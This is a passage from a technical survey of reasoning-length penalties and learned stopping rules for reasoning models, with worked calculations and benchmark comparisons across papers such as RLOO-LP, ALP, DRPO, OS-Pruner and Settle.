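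In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using GRPO with a linear length penalty of this kind. Compared with training without a penalty, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 76.1% on GSM8K, the easiest of four benchmarks, but only from 25.0% to 23.3% on AIME 2025, the hardest. The stopping rule predicts the largest loss where answers are most likely to be right. But the division by the standard deviation also makes the penalty strongest on easy questions, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

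Despite this distortion, penalizing length only in correct answers seems to make training more stable. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found this and calls the reason an open question. Part of the reason is probably that when every response in a group is wrong, the penalty doesn't favor the shorter ones, so the model gets no reward for failing quickly.

### RLOO-LP

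Arora and Zanette's own method, which later papers call RLOO-LP, charges a right answer according to how its length compares with other right answers to the same question. If those have an average length $m$ and a standard deviation $v$, the reward for a right answer is

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-m}{v}\right).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the average length. The length penalty therefore never exceeds $\alpha$, and a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one if $\alpha$ is below 1. The method scores each response by subtracting the average reward of the other responses from its own, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

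Writing $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the sigmoid's values at the shorter and longer lengths, continuing is worthwhile if

$$g > \frac{p\,\alpha(\sigma_2-\sigma_1)}{1-\alpha\sigma_2}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, $m = 3{,}000$ and $v = 1{,}000$. If $p = 0.9$ at 2,000 tokens, continuing to 3,000 must raise $p$ by 4.6 percentage points to keep the expected reward from falling. If $p = 0.9$ at 6,000 tokens, continuing to 7,000 must raise it by only 0.7 points, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. The reward therefore encourages the model to stop near the usual length, but gives it little incentive to stop once a chain has run far past that length.

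The spread $v$ matters even more. If right answers to an easy question average about 300 tokens, with a standard deviation of 10, then going 10 tokens over the average must raise accuracy by 4.9 points at $p = 0.9$ to offset the penalty. As a model's answer lengths become more consistent on easy questions, the penalty for each extra token grows, although the token takes no more compute to generate. Li, Lou and colleagues identified this problem.

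The trade-off looked mild in Arora and Zanette's experiments, which lasted 100 training steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used about 30% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost about one point of accuracy. Training with $\alpha = 0.2$ saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME 2024, compared with the same training at $\alpha = 0$.

Li, Lou and colleagues got a much worse result when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with RLOO-LP's reward. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the model scored 60.5% on MATH-500, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2024, both scored about 41%. When asked to rotate $7+2i$ by 90 degrees, the penalized model wrote a single garbled line and gave the wrong answer. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 raised accuracy on MATH-500 only to 76.0%. The shrinking spread can explain why accuracy fell on the easier problems. But Li,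 Lou and colleagues report using GRPO's standard scoring in all their experiments. If that includes the RLOO-LP runs, the division that Arora and Zanette had removed may have caused part of the drop.

Arora and Zanette also prove that the penalty preserves accuracy in an idealized setting. The proof assumes that the model can learn any distribution over responses to each question, and that at least one possible response is right. The best policy then always gives the shortest right response. These assumptions remove the stopping problem, because a model that can pick a right response directly doesn't need to think to find it.

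### ALP

The adaptive length penalty (ALP), from Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, charges right and wrong answers alike but sets a separate price for each question. The price per token is a constant $\beta$ times $s$, the share of sampled responses that are right. A floor keeps the price above zero: in a group of 16 responses, a question with no right response has the same price as a question with one. Continuing is worthwhile if

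$$g > \beta s d.$$

With $\beta = 0.0001$, ALP requires another 1,000 tokens to raise the chance of success by 9 percentage points on a question that the model solves 90% of the time, but by only 1 point on a question that it solves 10% of the time. A linear penalty on right answers alone has similar requirements across questions, but not within a question. If a chain on the easy question has gone wrong and has only a 10% chance of success, ALP still requires 9 points, while the linear penalty requires 1.4. ALP therefore discourages long failures more strongly on easy questions than on hard ones.

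A developer who wanted the most right answers for a given number of tokens would require the same gain from the last 1,000 tokens on every question. ALP's rule does not, so moving those tokens from the hard question to the easy one would lose about 1 point on the hard question and gain about 9 on the easy one. The rule is optimal only if a right answer to the hard question is worth nine times as much as a right answer to the easy one. A lower length penalty on hard questions may still help during training, when the model has yet to discover solutions.

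Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with ALP. Under a limit of 4,096 tokens, its average response on MATH-500 fell from 2,326 tokens to 646, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On AIME, accuracy rose from 22% to 24% with 42% fewer tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, just under the limit, so some of the accuracy gain probably comes from finishing before the limit. As intended, ALP also made the model spend relatively more tokens on harder problems. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. A model trained with RLOO-LP had a ratio of 4.57.

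The shorter responses used proportionally fewer words associated with checking. Average length fell by about half, but words such as "verify" and "confirm" fell by two thirds. A check seldom changes an answer that is already likely to be right, so a strong length penalty on easy questions removes checks early. Counting words is a crude way to measure checking, since a model can check a result without using such words.

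### DRPO

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the accuracy losses to how GRPO combines length and correctness. Its example has three correct responses, of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and three wrong ones. RLOO-LP's formula gives the correct responses rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The average for all six responses is 0.255, so the longest correct response gets a negative score, and training makes it less likely.

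These rewards correspond to $\alpha = 1$, which is outside the range that Arora and Zanette allow. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the longest response would earn 0.84 and still have a clearly positive score. At that strength, correct responses get negative scores mainly when nearly all the others are correct too, which is where shortening does the least harm. Subtracting an average also doesn't change which behavior earns the most reward. If a long correct answer earns only 0.20, the problem is the strength of the length penalty.

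Decoupled reward policy optimization (DRPO) avoids the negative scores by treating right and wrong responses separately. It raises the probability of right responses, with weights that shrink exponentially with length, and lowers the probability of wrong ones regardless of length. The weight of a right response is

$$\omega \propto e^{-L/(\kappa C)},$$

where $C$ is the maximum length and a smaller $\kappa$ favours short responses more strongly. The weights average 1 among the right responses to a question. Every right response thus has a positive weight, but a long one can still become less likely, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the short ones get a stronger push.

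The stopping rule depends on how DRPO balances the two sides. Right responses have the same total weight as wrong ones, however many there are of each. If a share $s$ of responses is right, each right one counts in proportion to $\omega/s$ and each wrong one in proportion to $-1/(1-s)$. Treating all wrong responses alike and ignoring DRPO's averaging over tokens, continuing from a weight of $\omega_1$ to a weight of 1 is worthwhile if

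$$g > p(1-s)(\omega_1 - 1).$$

With $C = 8{,}000$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a correct 2,000-token response has 1.28 times the weight of a correct 3,000-token one. If $p$ equals $s$, the extra 1,000 tokens must raise accuracy by 2.6 points if it starts at 10% or 90%, and by 7.1 points if it starts at 50%. Unlike the other penalties on correct answers, DRPO requires the largest gain on questions that the model solves half the time.

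DRPO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response on four benchmarks from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and lowered its accuracy by 2.6%. In the same tests, RLOO-LP cut the average length from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. Li, Chen and colleagues capped responses at about 8,000 tokens in training and testing, so the comparison covers only fairly short reasoning chains.

### Repairs from 2026

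Peng and colleagues trace the trouble to the average that GRPO subtracts. With a linear charge on right answers, a right response of $L$ tokens has a score, before any division, of

$$(1-s) - c(L - s\bar{L}),$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average length of the right responses. Suppose a quarter of the responses are right and these average 4,000 tokens. The formula compares each of them with 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, because the wrong responses bring down the average. With $c = 0.0001$, a right response of average length scores 0.45 instead of 0.75.

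This dilution, as Peng and colleagues call it, weakens the reward for being right. It doesn't affect the choice between two right responses, whose scores still differ by $c$ times the difference in length. Their fix, decoupled advantages, calculates a correctness score over all responses and a length score over only the right ones, then combines them. A right response of typical length keeps its full credit. The length score uses the same sigmoid as RLOO-LP, multiplied by the success rate $s$ and a strength $\beta$.

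Hard questions now carry almost no penalty for longer thinking, because only right answers are penalized for length and the penalty is also multiplied by the success rate. In the earlier example with an average of 3,000 tokens and $\beta = 0.2$, going from 2,000 tokens to 3,000 must add 3.7 points of accuracy to be worthwhile at 90% accuracy, but only 0.05 at 10%.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, decoupled advantages gave an average accuracy of 68.5% with 4,908 tokens, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 tokens without a penalty. When Peng and colleagues removed the scaling by success rate, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. When they removed the decoupling instead, accuracy was 25.4%, but the average response grew from 9,616 tokens to 11,111. Removing the decoupling restores dilution, so responses should have become shorter if dilution penalized right answers too heavily.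 The scaling seems to protect accuracy, while the decoupling mostly makes the length signal more effective. The accuracy differences are uncertain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

Group-relative reward rescaling, the method of Li, Lou and colleagues, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha L/\bar{L}}.$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average length of all responses to the question. A wrong answer still earns zero, so with rewards of 0 and 1 this is another way to charge only right answers. It also works when rewards come in degrees, as with ratings of chatbot replies. Continuing is worthwhile if

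$$g > \frac{p\,\alpha d}{\bar{L}+\alpha L}.$$

The penalty for an extra token depends on the average length of right answers, not the spread of their lengths, which corrects the main flaw in RLOO-LP. On the easy question where right answers have about 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 10, another 10 tokens must add 0.7 points instead of 4.9, with $\alpha = 0.33$. A right answer also always earns some reward, however long it is.

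Li, Lou and colleagues choose $\alpha$ in a short trial at the start of training. They take the largest value at which a correct response of average length almost never scores below zero, excluding groups in which every response gets the top reward. This protects the learning signal, but the resulting penalty isn't based on what tokens cost.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy must rise for each reward to favour continuing from 2,000 tokens to 3,000. It assumes that the model's current accuracy equals its success rate on the question. Where the formula needs them, it also assumes an average length of 3,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000.

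| Reward | Setting | Required gain at 90% accuracy | Required gain at 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform charge | $c = 0.0001$ | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Linear charge on right answers | $c = 0.0001$ | 12.9 | 1.4 |
| RLOO-LP | $\alpha = 0.2$ | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| ALP | $\beta = 0.0001$ | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| DRPO | $\kappa = 0.5$ | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Decoupled advantages | $\beta = 0.2$ | 3.7 | 0.05 |
| Group-relative rescaling | $\alpha = 0.33$ | 8.1 | 0.9 |

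A different setting would raise or lower a whole row, so the ratio between the columns is more informative than the numbers. Four of the methods require nine times as much from the likely success as from the likely failure, and decoupled advantages require 81 times as much.

Rescaling nevertheless achieved higher accuracy than GRPO with fewer tokens. After 1,000 training steps with rescaling, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 using 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens with GRPO. On MATH-500, it scored 94.0% using 1,764 tokens, compared with 92.1% and 5,006 tokens. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that shorter responses concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter.

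He, Zhou and colleagues drop the assumption that shorter is better. Their method, contrastive accuracy reward estimation (CARE), samples 16 responses to a question and splits them into a shorter and a longer half. If the shorter half is more accurate, CARE subtracts a fixed amount per token from every reward. If the longer half is more accurate, it adds the same amount per token, and if they tie it does neither. With their training limit of 6,144 tokens, every 1,000 tokens changes the reward by about 0.16. When CARE rewards length, writing another 1,000 tokens therefore raises the expected reward even if it lowers accuracy by up to 16 percentage points.

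A difference in accuracy between the halves also doesn't show that length caused it. Chains that have gone wrong often run long, so the shorter half can be more accurate even if stopping the long chains earlier would fix none of them. The signal is also noisy: for Qwen3-4B, when all 16 responses showed a preference, a random eight of them showed the same preference only 74% of the time. Despite these problems, CARE raised that model's average accuracy on four benchmarks to 57.4% with 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 for GRPO and 54.9% and 7,389 for ALP.

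### The most accurate length

Each of these papers tested its own method in its own setup, whereas Nohara and colleagues varied the penalty and kept the rest of the training fixed. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO at several strengths, and two Qwen3 models with ALP alone. They plotted each resulting model by average length and accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, and did the same for the DeepSeek model on programming tasks.

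Accuracy usually rose with length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best penalized model, trained with ALP, beat the unpenalized one while using about half the tokens. All three penalties produced this pattern for the DeepSeek model, which suggests that the length a penalty leads to matters more than its formula. However, DRPO trained unstably in preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose responses to the same question varied widely in length. Nohara and colleagues attribute the instability to DRPO's averaging over each response's tokens.

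They checked two other explanations for the peak with the DeepSeek model. One was that long responses hit the test limit of 32,000 tokens, but the pattern remained when they doubled the limit. The other was that heavily penalized models learned less because they processed fewer tokens, but these models still did worse when every run had the same computing time, which gave them more training steps.

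The length at which accuracy peaks depends on the questions. On AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. For the same trained models, accuracy was therefore highest with a penalty on one year's competition and without one on the next. Nohara and colleagues point out that AIME 2025 was their hardest benchmark, so the peak there may lie beyond the lengths they tested. With 30 problems in each competition, the choice of problems could also account for some of the difference.

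Accuracy declines at long lengths because single responses stray more often from the most common answer, even though that answer is right on more problems. Nohara and colleagues measured both effects with 16 or 64 samples per problem. At long lengths, they found increases in mode accuracy, the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, and in mode leakage, the average share of samples that give some other answer.

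An invented example shows how both can rise while single samples become less accurate. With short thinking, a model answers one question correctly 40% of the time but gives the same plausible wrong answer 45% of the time. It answers a second question correctly 90% of the time. With longer thinking, it answers the first question correctly 38% of the time, and its errors are spread over many answers instead of concentrated on one. Its accuracy on the second question falls to 80% because longer thinking creates more chances to make a mistake. Average accuracy falls from 65% to 59%, but the most common answer is now correct on both questions instead of one.

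Longer thinking would have this effect if it exposed mistakes that many chains share while adding errors specific to each chain. Those added errors mostly lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most common even when most samples are wrong. The study measures how much the answers vary but doesn't trace where in the chains the variation arises.

The best length therefore depends on how someone uses the answers. Someone who takes a single response should prefer a model near the peak in single-sample accuracy, while someone who samples many and takes the most common answer can benefit from longer thinking, though each sample then takes more compute. The rewards in this section score one response at a time, so none of them trains a model to stop at the best point for majority voting.

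## Training the stopping decision itself

Some neural networks learned when to stop computing long before reasoning models existed. Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves of Google DeepMind published in 2016, lets a network vary the number of internal steps it takes for each input. The network outputs a halting value between 0 and 1 after every step and stops once these values add up to almost 1. Training penalizes each step. PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, instead treats the halting value as the probability of stopping now if the network hasn't already stopped. With values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 at three steps, the network stops at the first with probability 0.2 and at each of the other two with probability 0.4. Training minimizes the average error, weighted by these probabilities, plus a penalty for deviating from a preset distribution of stopping times.

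### OS-Pruner

*OS-Pruner* also averages over stopping points, but it subtracts reward for each token instead of using PonderNet's penalty. To produce its training data, the reasoning model writes a full chain of thought for each of about 40,000 competition problems with known answers. A program then returns to the end of every paragraph, closes the thinking section there, opens an answer box and records the model's answer. Comparing each forced answer with the answer key gives $r_i$, the reward for stopping at paragraph $i$ after the deduction for tokens. Because the reasoning model stays frozen, the program has to collect these answers only once, which took about four days on four GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

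The stopping policy is a small addition to the model. At the end of each paragraph, it processes the model's internal activations with retrained copies of the last two layers and outputs a stopping probability, $\pi_i$. For a chain of $T$ paragraphs, the expected reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[\prod_{j<i}(1-\pi_j)\Big]\,\pi_i\, r_i.$$

In a chain of four 500-token paragraphs, the answers a model gives when forced to stop after each paragraph might be wrong, wrong, right and right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.00005 per token, stopping after each paragraph gives a total reward of −0.025, −0.05, 0.925 and 0.90, respectively. A policy that stops with probability 0.5 after each of the first three paragraphs gets an average reward of 0.20, while one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.74.

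Raising $\pi_i$ changes the expected reward in proportion to $r_i - C_i$, where $C_i$ is the average reward from continuing along this chain under the current policy. The same comparison determines how RLVR updates the probability of the closing token, but here it is much less noisy because a single chain supplies the reward for every possible stop. Prefixes with similar activations get similar stopping probabilities, so the policy can't learn a separate decision for each chain, and training therefore aims at the achievable optimum rather than the hindsight optimum.

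Training from scratch with a low penalty for continuing failed because the policy soon continued to the end almost every time. This probably happened because the factor $h(1-h)$ from the earlier calculation makes the learning signal vanish once stopping becomes very unlikely. *OS-Pruner* avoids this by starting with a fairly high penalty, which forces the policy to learn to stop early, and then lowering it in stages. Both accuracy and length jumped after each reduction.

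The results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model depend heavily on the price and the benchmark. AIME here combines the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

| Token price in training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 77.4% | 3,377 | 48.0% | 9,873 |
| 0 | 81.3% | 2,114 | 47.1% | 9,190 |
| 0.00005 | 80.1% | 1,593 | 41.2% | 6,412 |
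| 0.0001 | 78.1% | 1,325 | 33.0% | 3,516 |

The paper's text reports 52.8% fewer tokens and a 2.7-point gain on MATH-500, using a length penalty of 0.00005. Its summary table instead lists the result for a penalty of 0.0001, which uses 1,325 tokens, saves 60.8% and gains only 0.7 points. The mismatch may arise because the two results are almost tied on the paper's combined score for accuracy and length. The text also says "the same policy" is cautious on AIME, where it saves 6.9%, but that figure belongs to the policy trained with no length penalty. The policy that saves 52.8% on MATH-500 loses 6.8 points on AIME.

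Stopping early can be the right choice even if it lowers accuracy, depending on the penalty per token. At a penalty of 0.00005, letting the model finish on AIME scores $0.480 - 0.494 = -0.014$ (accuracy minus the total token penalty), while the policy trained at that penalty scores 0.091. But the policy trained at twice the penalty scores 0.154 when evaluated at 0.00005, so the first policy still continues too often. Part of the reason may be that the training data left out every chain that hadn't ended within 15,000 tokens, so it contained few of the hopeless chains that hard problems produce.

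The same calculation applies to DRPO-7B, a version of the DeepSeek model already trained with DRPO's strongest length penalty. With a stopping penalty of 0.0001 per token, early stopping cut its AIME chains from 4,359 tokens to 2,006, and accuracy fell from 44.4% to 36.9%. That trade is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth 10,000 tokens, as this penalty implies, but not if it is worth more than about 31,000. On MATH-500, the same policy saved 26.4% of the tokens without losing accuracy.

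The gains on MATH-500 also depend on the answer format. The DeepSeek model often finishes a calculation in its answer section, but the answer box leaves no room for this. Without early stopping, the model's accuracy is 77.4% with the box and 91.8% when it may answer freely. Early stopping at a price of 0.00005 raises accuracy by 2.7 points with the box but lowers it by 3.5 points, to 88.3%, when the model may answer freely.

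On AIME, free answers nearly eliminate the loss of accuracy, but they also eliminate most of the token savings. At a penalty of 0.0001, the thinking section shrinks from 9,874 tokens to 3,601, but the answer section grows from 366 to 5,220 because the model continues reasoning there. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b mostly doesn't do this, and its answer sections on MATH-500 stay at around ten tokens.

### Settle

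A second approach trains the model's own closing token. *SETTLE* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) takes its training labels from Liu and Wang's work on answer convergence. A program forces an answer at up to 40 points in a finished chain, usually at paragraph breaks, and compares each with the answer forced at the end. The program labels a point "stop" if its answer and all later ones match the final answer, and "continue" otherwise. In one chain about a pie chart, the forced answer at 1,235 tokens was 107 degrees, which was correct, but it then changed to 106 and later returned to 107. The "stop" labels begin only at 1,573 tokens, where the answer had settled.

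Let $p$ be the closing token's probability at a labelled point, and let $y$ be 1 for "stop" and 0 for "continue". The loss at that point is

$$-\,w\,y\log p \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The weight $w$ is 0.10 in the main experiments, so failing to stop at a settled answer counts a tenth as much as stopping at an unsettled one. If the answers at similar-looking prefixes have settled in a share $s$ of cases, the loss is smallest when

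$$p = \frac{ws}{ws + 1 - s}.$$

With $w = 0.10$, the closing token should have a probability of 9% when $s$ is 50%, 47% when $s$ is 90%, and 91% when $s$ is 99%. These chances accumulate, so over ten points with $s = 50\%$ a model has a 61% chance of stopping, unless the sampling settings suppress less probable tokens.

At all other positions, training adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from those of the original model. Without this penalty, the model repeated the closing token or never gave an answer, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.03%. Strengthening the penalty from 0.05 to 0.40 lengthened the average response from 2,057 tokens to 2,695, so the penalty also affects the balance between accuracy and length.

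Training takes little compute. Brown and colleagues used 1,000 chains on 50 problems, and one run took about an hour on a single GPU. After training, the model needs no extra program or trial answers. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the average response fell 39.9%, from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and accuracy changed from 95.2% to 94.7% (−0.5 points, 95% interval −1.3 to +0.3). Cutting the original model off at 4,096 tokens gave 87.7% accuracy with an average of 3,115 tokens.

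Imitating shorter chains worked less well. Brown and colleagues cut the same training chains at their first settled answer and trained the model to reproduce the shortened chains. At about 2,350 tokens per response, this reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for Settle with $w = 0.25$. Imitation teaches one stopping point per chain, along with the exact wording before it, while Settle marks every later point as an acceptable place to stop. Adding a KL penalty to imitation raised its accuracy to 93.0%, but responses lengthened to 3,884 tokens.

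The savings are plausible because answers often settle early. In 87.8% of the original model's chains on MATH-500, a right answer appeared before the end and stayed right at every later check. In these chains, the answer had settled by a median of 21.1% of the way through.

Settle also bears on whether models already have the information they need to decide when to stop. Brown and colleagues gave the original and trained models identical pairs of prefixes to test whether the closing token's probability predicted which correct answers would last. Both prefixes in a pair had the same number of tokens and a currently correct answer, but only one answer would stay correct. The trained model assigned the closing token a higher probability after the prefix whose answer lasted in about 70% of pairs, and the original model did so in about 50%, which is chance. The original model's closing probability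 therefore carried almost no information about which answers would last. Training on 50 problems was enough to make it somewhat informative, so the evidence was probably already present in the model's activations.

### Why a settled answer is a different target

A settled answer can be wrong, and whether an answer has settled doesn't determine whether the model should stop. Suppose the forced answer at one prefix is wrong, and 2,000 more tokens would correct it in 20% of continuations. At a second prefix the forced answer is right, and 2,000 more tokens would make it wrong in 20% of continuations. Both answers have settled with probability 80%, so Settle's labels give the same closing probability at both prefixes. But with a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the expected reward for continuing from the first prefix is $0.20 - 0.10 = 0.10$, compared with 0 for stopping. At the second, it is $0.80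 - 0.10 = 0.70$, compared with 1 for stopping. The optimal rule therefore continues from the first prefix and stops at the second.

The labels also don't depend on the token price. If tokens cost four times as much, the optimal rule would stop at the first prefix too, but every label would stay the same. A developer can make the model stop sooner by raising $w$, but $w$ doesn't correspond to any particular price.

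The opposite problem occurs when a model moves from one wrong answer to another until the end. Its answer never settles early, so the points along the way are labelled "continue", although stopping would save tokens without losing a correct answer. In the training data for Qwen3-4B, 1,647 of 40,000 labelled points had only wrong answers from there on. Settle's rule labelled 689 of them "stop" and 958 "continue".

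Even the "stop" labels are uncertain, because each one describes a single continuation, and another sample from the same prefix might have changed the answer. Also, 45.9% of the training chains reached the 8,192-token limit, so some answers count as settled only because the chain was cut off.

None of this made much difference on MATH-500, where the model is usually right. When Brown and colleagues used the answer key and marked "stop" only for answers that were right and stayed right, accuracy was 94.4% with 2,961 tokens, almost the same as before. Results varied more on other benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, which has harder competition problems, Settle used 36% fewer tokens and accuracy rose 3.8 points. On Minerva, which has university-level science and mathematics questions, it used 49% fewer tokens and accuracy fell 3.7 points. On 128 especially hard development problems, the standard weight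 lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 80.5%. Keeping that loss within one point required a weight of 0.025, which saved only 8% of tokens on AMC 2023, another competition set.

### Other labels and training signals

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev et al., 2026) uses an earlier target than Settle: the first point where the model derives its final answer. A second language model finds this point in each finished chain. A classifier then learns from the reasoning model's activations to predict, at every token, whether that point has passed. Thinking ends when most of the last ten predictions are positive. This shortened chains by 14% to 55% on average across four benchmarks.

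The final answer may be wrong here too. The label also counts everything after the first derivation of that answer as a place to stop, even if the chain switches to another answer before returning, whereas Settle waits until the last change. Like the ratio that Huang and colleagues measured, the label can be computed only after the chain has ended.

In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ESTAR*, combine three components.

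First, the model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, and a small classifier predicts whether that answer matches the one from the full chain. Only these two answers have to match, so the forced answer may change in between. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write a stop token where the classifier predicts a match. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards stop tokens where the forced answer is correct, with a bonus for early ones. Together, these steps cut the average chain from 4,799 tokens to 1,290 on four benchmarks, while accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%.

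During reinforcement learning, a stop token ends the response only if the forced answer matches the answer key. Otherwise the model continues, so it can try several stopping points until one gives a correct answer. A deployed model has no answer key and relies instead on the classifier, which predicts only whether the forced answer agrees with the model's own final answer. The MATH-500 result, in which chains shrank to about a sixth of their length, needs particular caution because Wang and colleagues generated the fine-tuning examples from MATH-500 itself.

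S-GRPO, which Dai, Yang and Si introduced in 2025, needs no separate classifier. It cuts one reasoning chain at several points, forces an answer at each, and compares the results using GRPO. The first right answer gets a reward of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/4, while wrong answers get 0. Suppose there are two cuts, the first answer is right with probability $p$, and continuing corrects some wrong answers without making any right ones wrong. The second cut then has a higher average reward only if accuracy rises by more than $p/2$. If accuracy is 60% at the first cut, it must rise above 90% at the second, whether that cut comes 50 or 5,000 tokens later. The reward therefore strongly favours early stops, but it doesn't directly penalise the number of tokens.

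| Method | Good stopping point in training | What training changes | Role of token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Pruner | Accuracy minus token cost is at least as high as from continuing | A small policy beside a frozen model | Explicit price per token |
| Settle | The forced answer agrees with all later ones | The model's closing token | None in the labels |
| TERMINATOR | The model has derived its eventual answer | A classifier beside a frozen model | None |
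| ESTAR | The forced answer matches the final one, or the key during reinforcement learning | A classifier and a new stop token | Bonus for stopping early |
| S-GRPO | The forced answer is right, preferably for the first time | The whole model | Reward halves with each further right answer |

### When learned rules beat simple thresholds

A learned rule needs training data, so it is worth using only if it does better than a threshold on a single signal such as confidence. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tests this with LearnStop, a logistic regression. Its inputs are the confidence and entropy of a forced answer, how often that answer has recurred, the number of tokens used so far and the frequency of words such as "wait".

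The July 2026 version measures how much accuracy each rule gained over a fixed token limit with the same average length. Across two main models and five benchmarks, LearnStop clearly beat the best single-signal threshold in two of ten cases, by 2.8 points for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K and by 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. On AIME, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a broad set of multiple-choice questions), the best threshold did slightly better in every case, but never clearly so.

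Dong and colleagues attribute the pattern to how answers develop. On free-form mathematics, many answers become right early but then waver, and no single signal reliably shows when to stop. On multiple-choice questions, confidence alone is informative. On very hard problems, many chains never reach a right answer, so there are few good points at which to stop early.

A second version of the study has a stricter test and more realistic baselines. Qwen3-8B's full accuracy on MATH-500 is 92.0% in this version, up from 58.2% in the July version. Each rule may lose at most 5% of questions, meaning those the model would have answered correctly if it had thought to the end. The researchers set each rule's threshold on half of the questions and measured the savings on the other half. To set the thresholds, they used a statistical test with at most a 5% chance of approving an unsafe one.

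Under this limit, LearnStop saved more tokens than four single-signal rules combined in 13 of 15 pairings of model and benchmark. A signal that is sometimes confident in a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to stay within the limit, and then it stops few chains early. But a plain token limit, the same for every question, also beat the single-signal rules in 13 of the 15 pairings. It is therefore the more demanding baseline, and against it LearnStop's record is mixed:

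| Model and benchmark | Plain token limit | Single-signal rules | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 33.6% saved | 38.5% saved | 50.6% saved |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 13.7% saved | 8.1% saved | 25.2% saved |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 31.1% saved | 16.6% saved | 26.0% saved |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 33.4% saved | 25.6% saved | 19.2% saved |

The plain limit does well on MMLU-Pro because the models get 18% to 41% of those questions wrong even after full thinking. Stopping a chain that would end in a wrong answer can't lose a right one. The limit stops all such chains that run long, while a rule that waits for signs of success lets many of them continue.

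The choice of label matters for the same reason. In the second version, LearnStop learns to predict whether stopping is safe, meaning that the forced answer is right or that full thinking would end with a wrong answer anyway. When Dong and colleagues trained the same classifier to predict only whether the forced answer was right, it saved 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points less with the Qwen3 models on mathematics. Predicting only whether the forced answer was right did better in a few other pairings of model and benchmark, including MATH-500 with both DeepSeek models.

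LearnStop's lead also depends on how much its forced answers cost. The savings above assume that the program can branch off a forced answer and resume the chain without processing the prefix again. If a provider bills for the prefix each time, LearnStop with 14 checks per chain loses its lead on mathematics once the price of a prefix token reaches 2.6% to 7.9% of the price of a generated one. At 25%, a typical rate without caching, it saves nothing in these cases. *OS-Pruner* and Settle avoid this problem because they need forced answers only during training.

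If a developer can retrain the model, doing so may save far more tokens than applying a stopping rule from outside. AdaptThink-7B is a DeepSeek model further trained with reinforcement learning to skip thinking on questions that are easy for it. On MATH-500, it used 56.3% fewer tokens than the original model with slightly higher accuracy, while the best outside rule saved 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, however, AdaptThink saved only 19.6% and lost 9.5% of the questions, nearly twice what the other rules were allowed to lose.

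Learning also doesn't make a rule safer on unfamiliar questions. Dong and colleagues set up rules on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another. The plain limit and LearnStop each lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 transfers, mostly when the new questions needed longer thinking. When the rules were moved from GSM8K to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, the plain limit lost 22.6% of the questions and LearnStop lost 21.6%. Choosing new thresholds on questions from the new benchmark brought the average loss back below 5% in every case, even without retraining LearnStop's classifier.

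## How far trained models stop from the optimum

A model's loss from poor stopping is the achievable optimum's reward minus the reward from the model's own stopping, for a stated penalty per token. Nobody can compute the achievable optimum for a real chain of thought, but its reward lies between that of any working rule that uses only the prefix and that of the hindsight optimum.

### Why hindsight exaggerates waste

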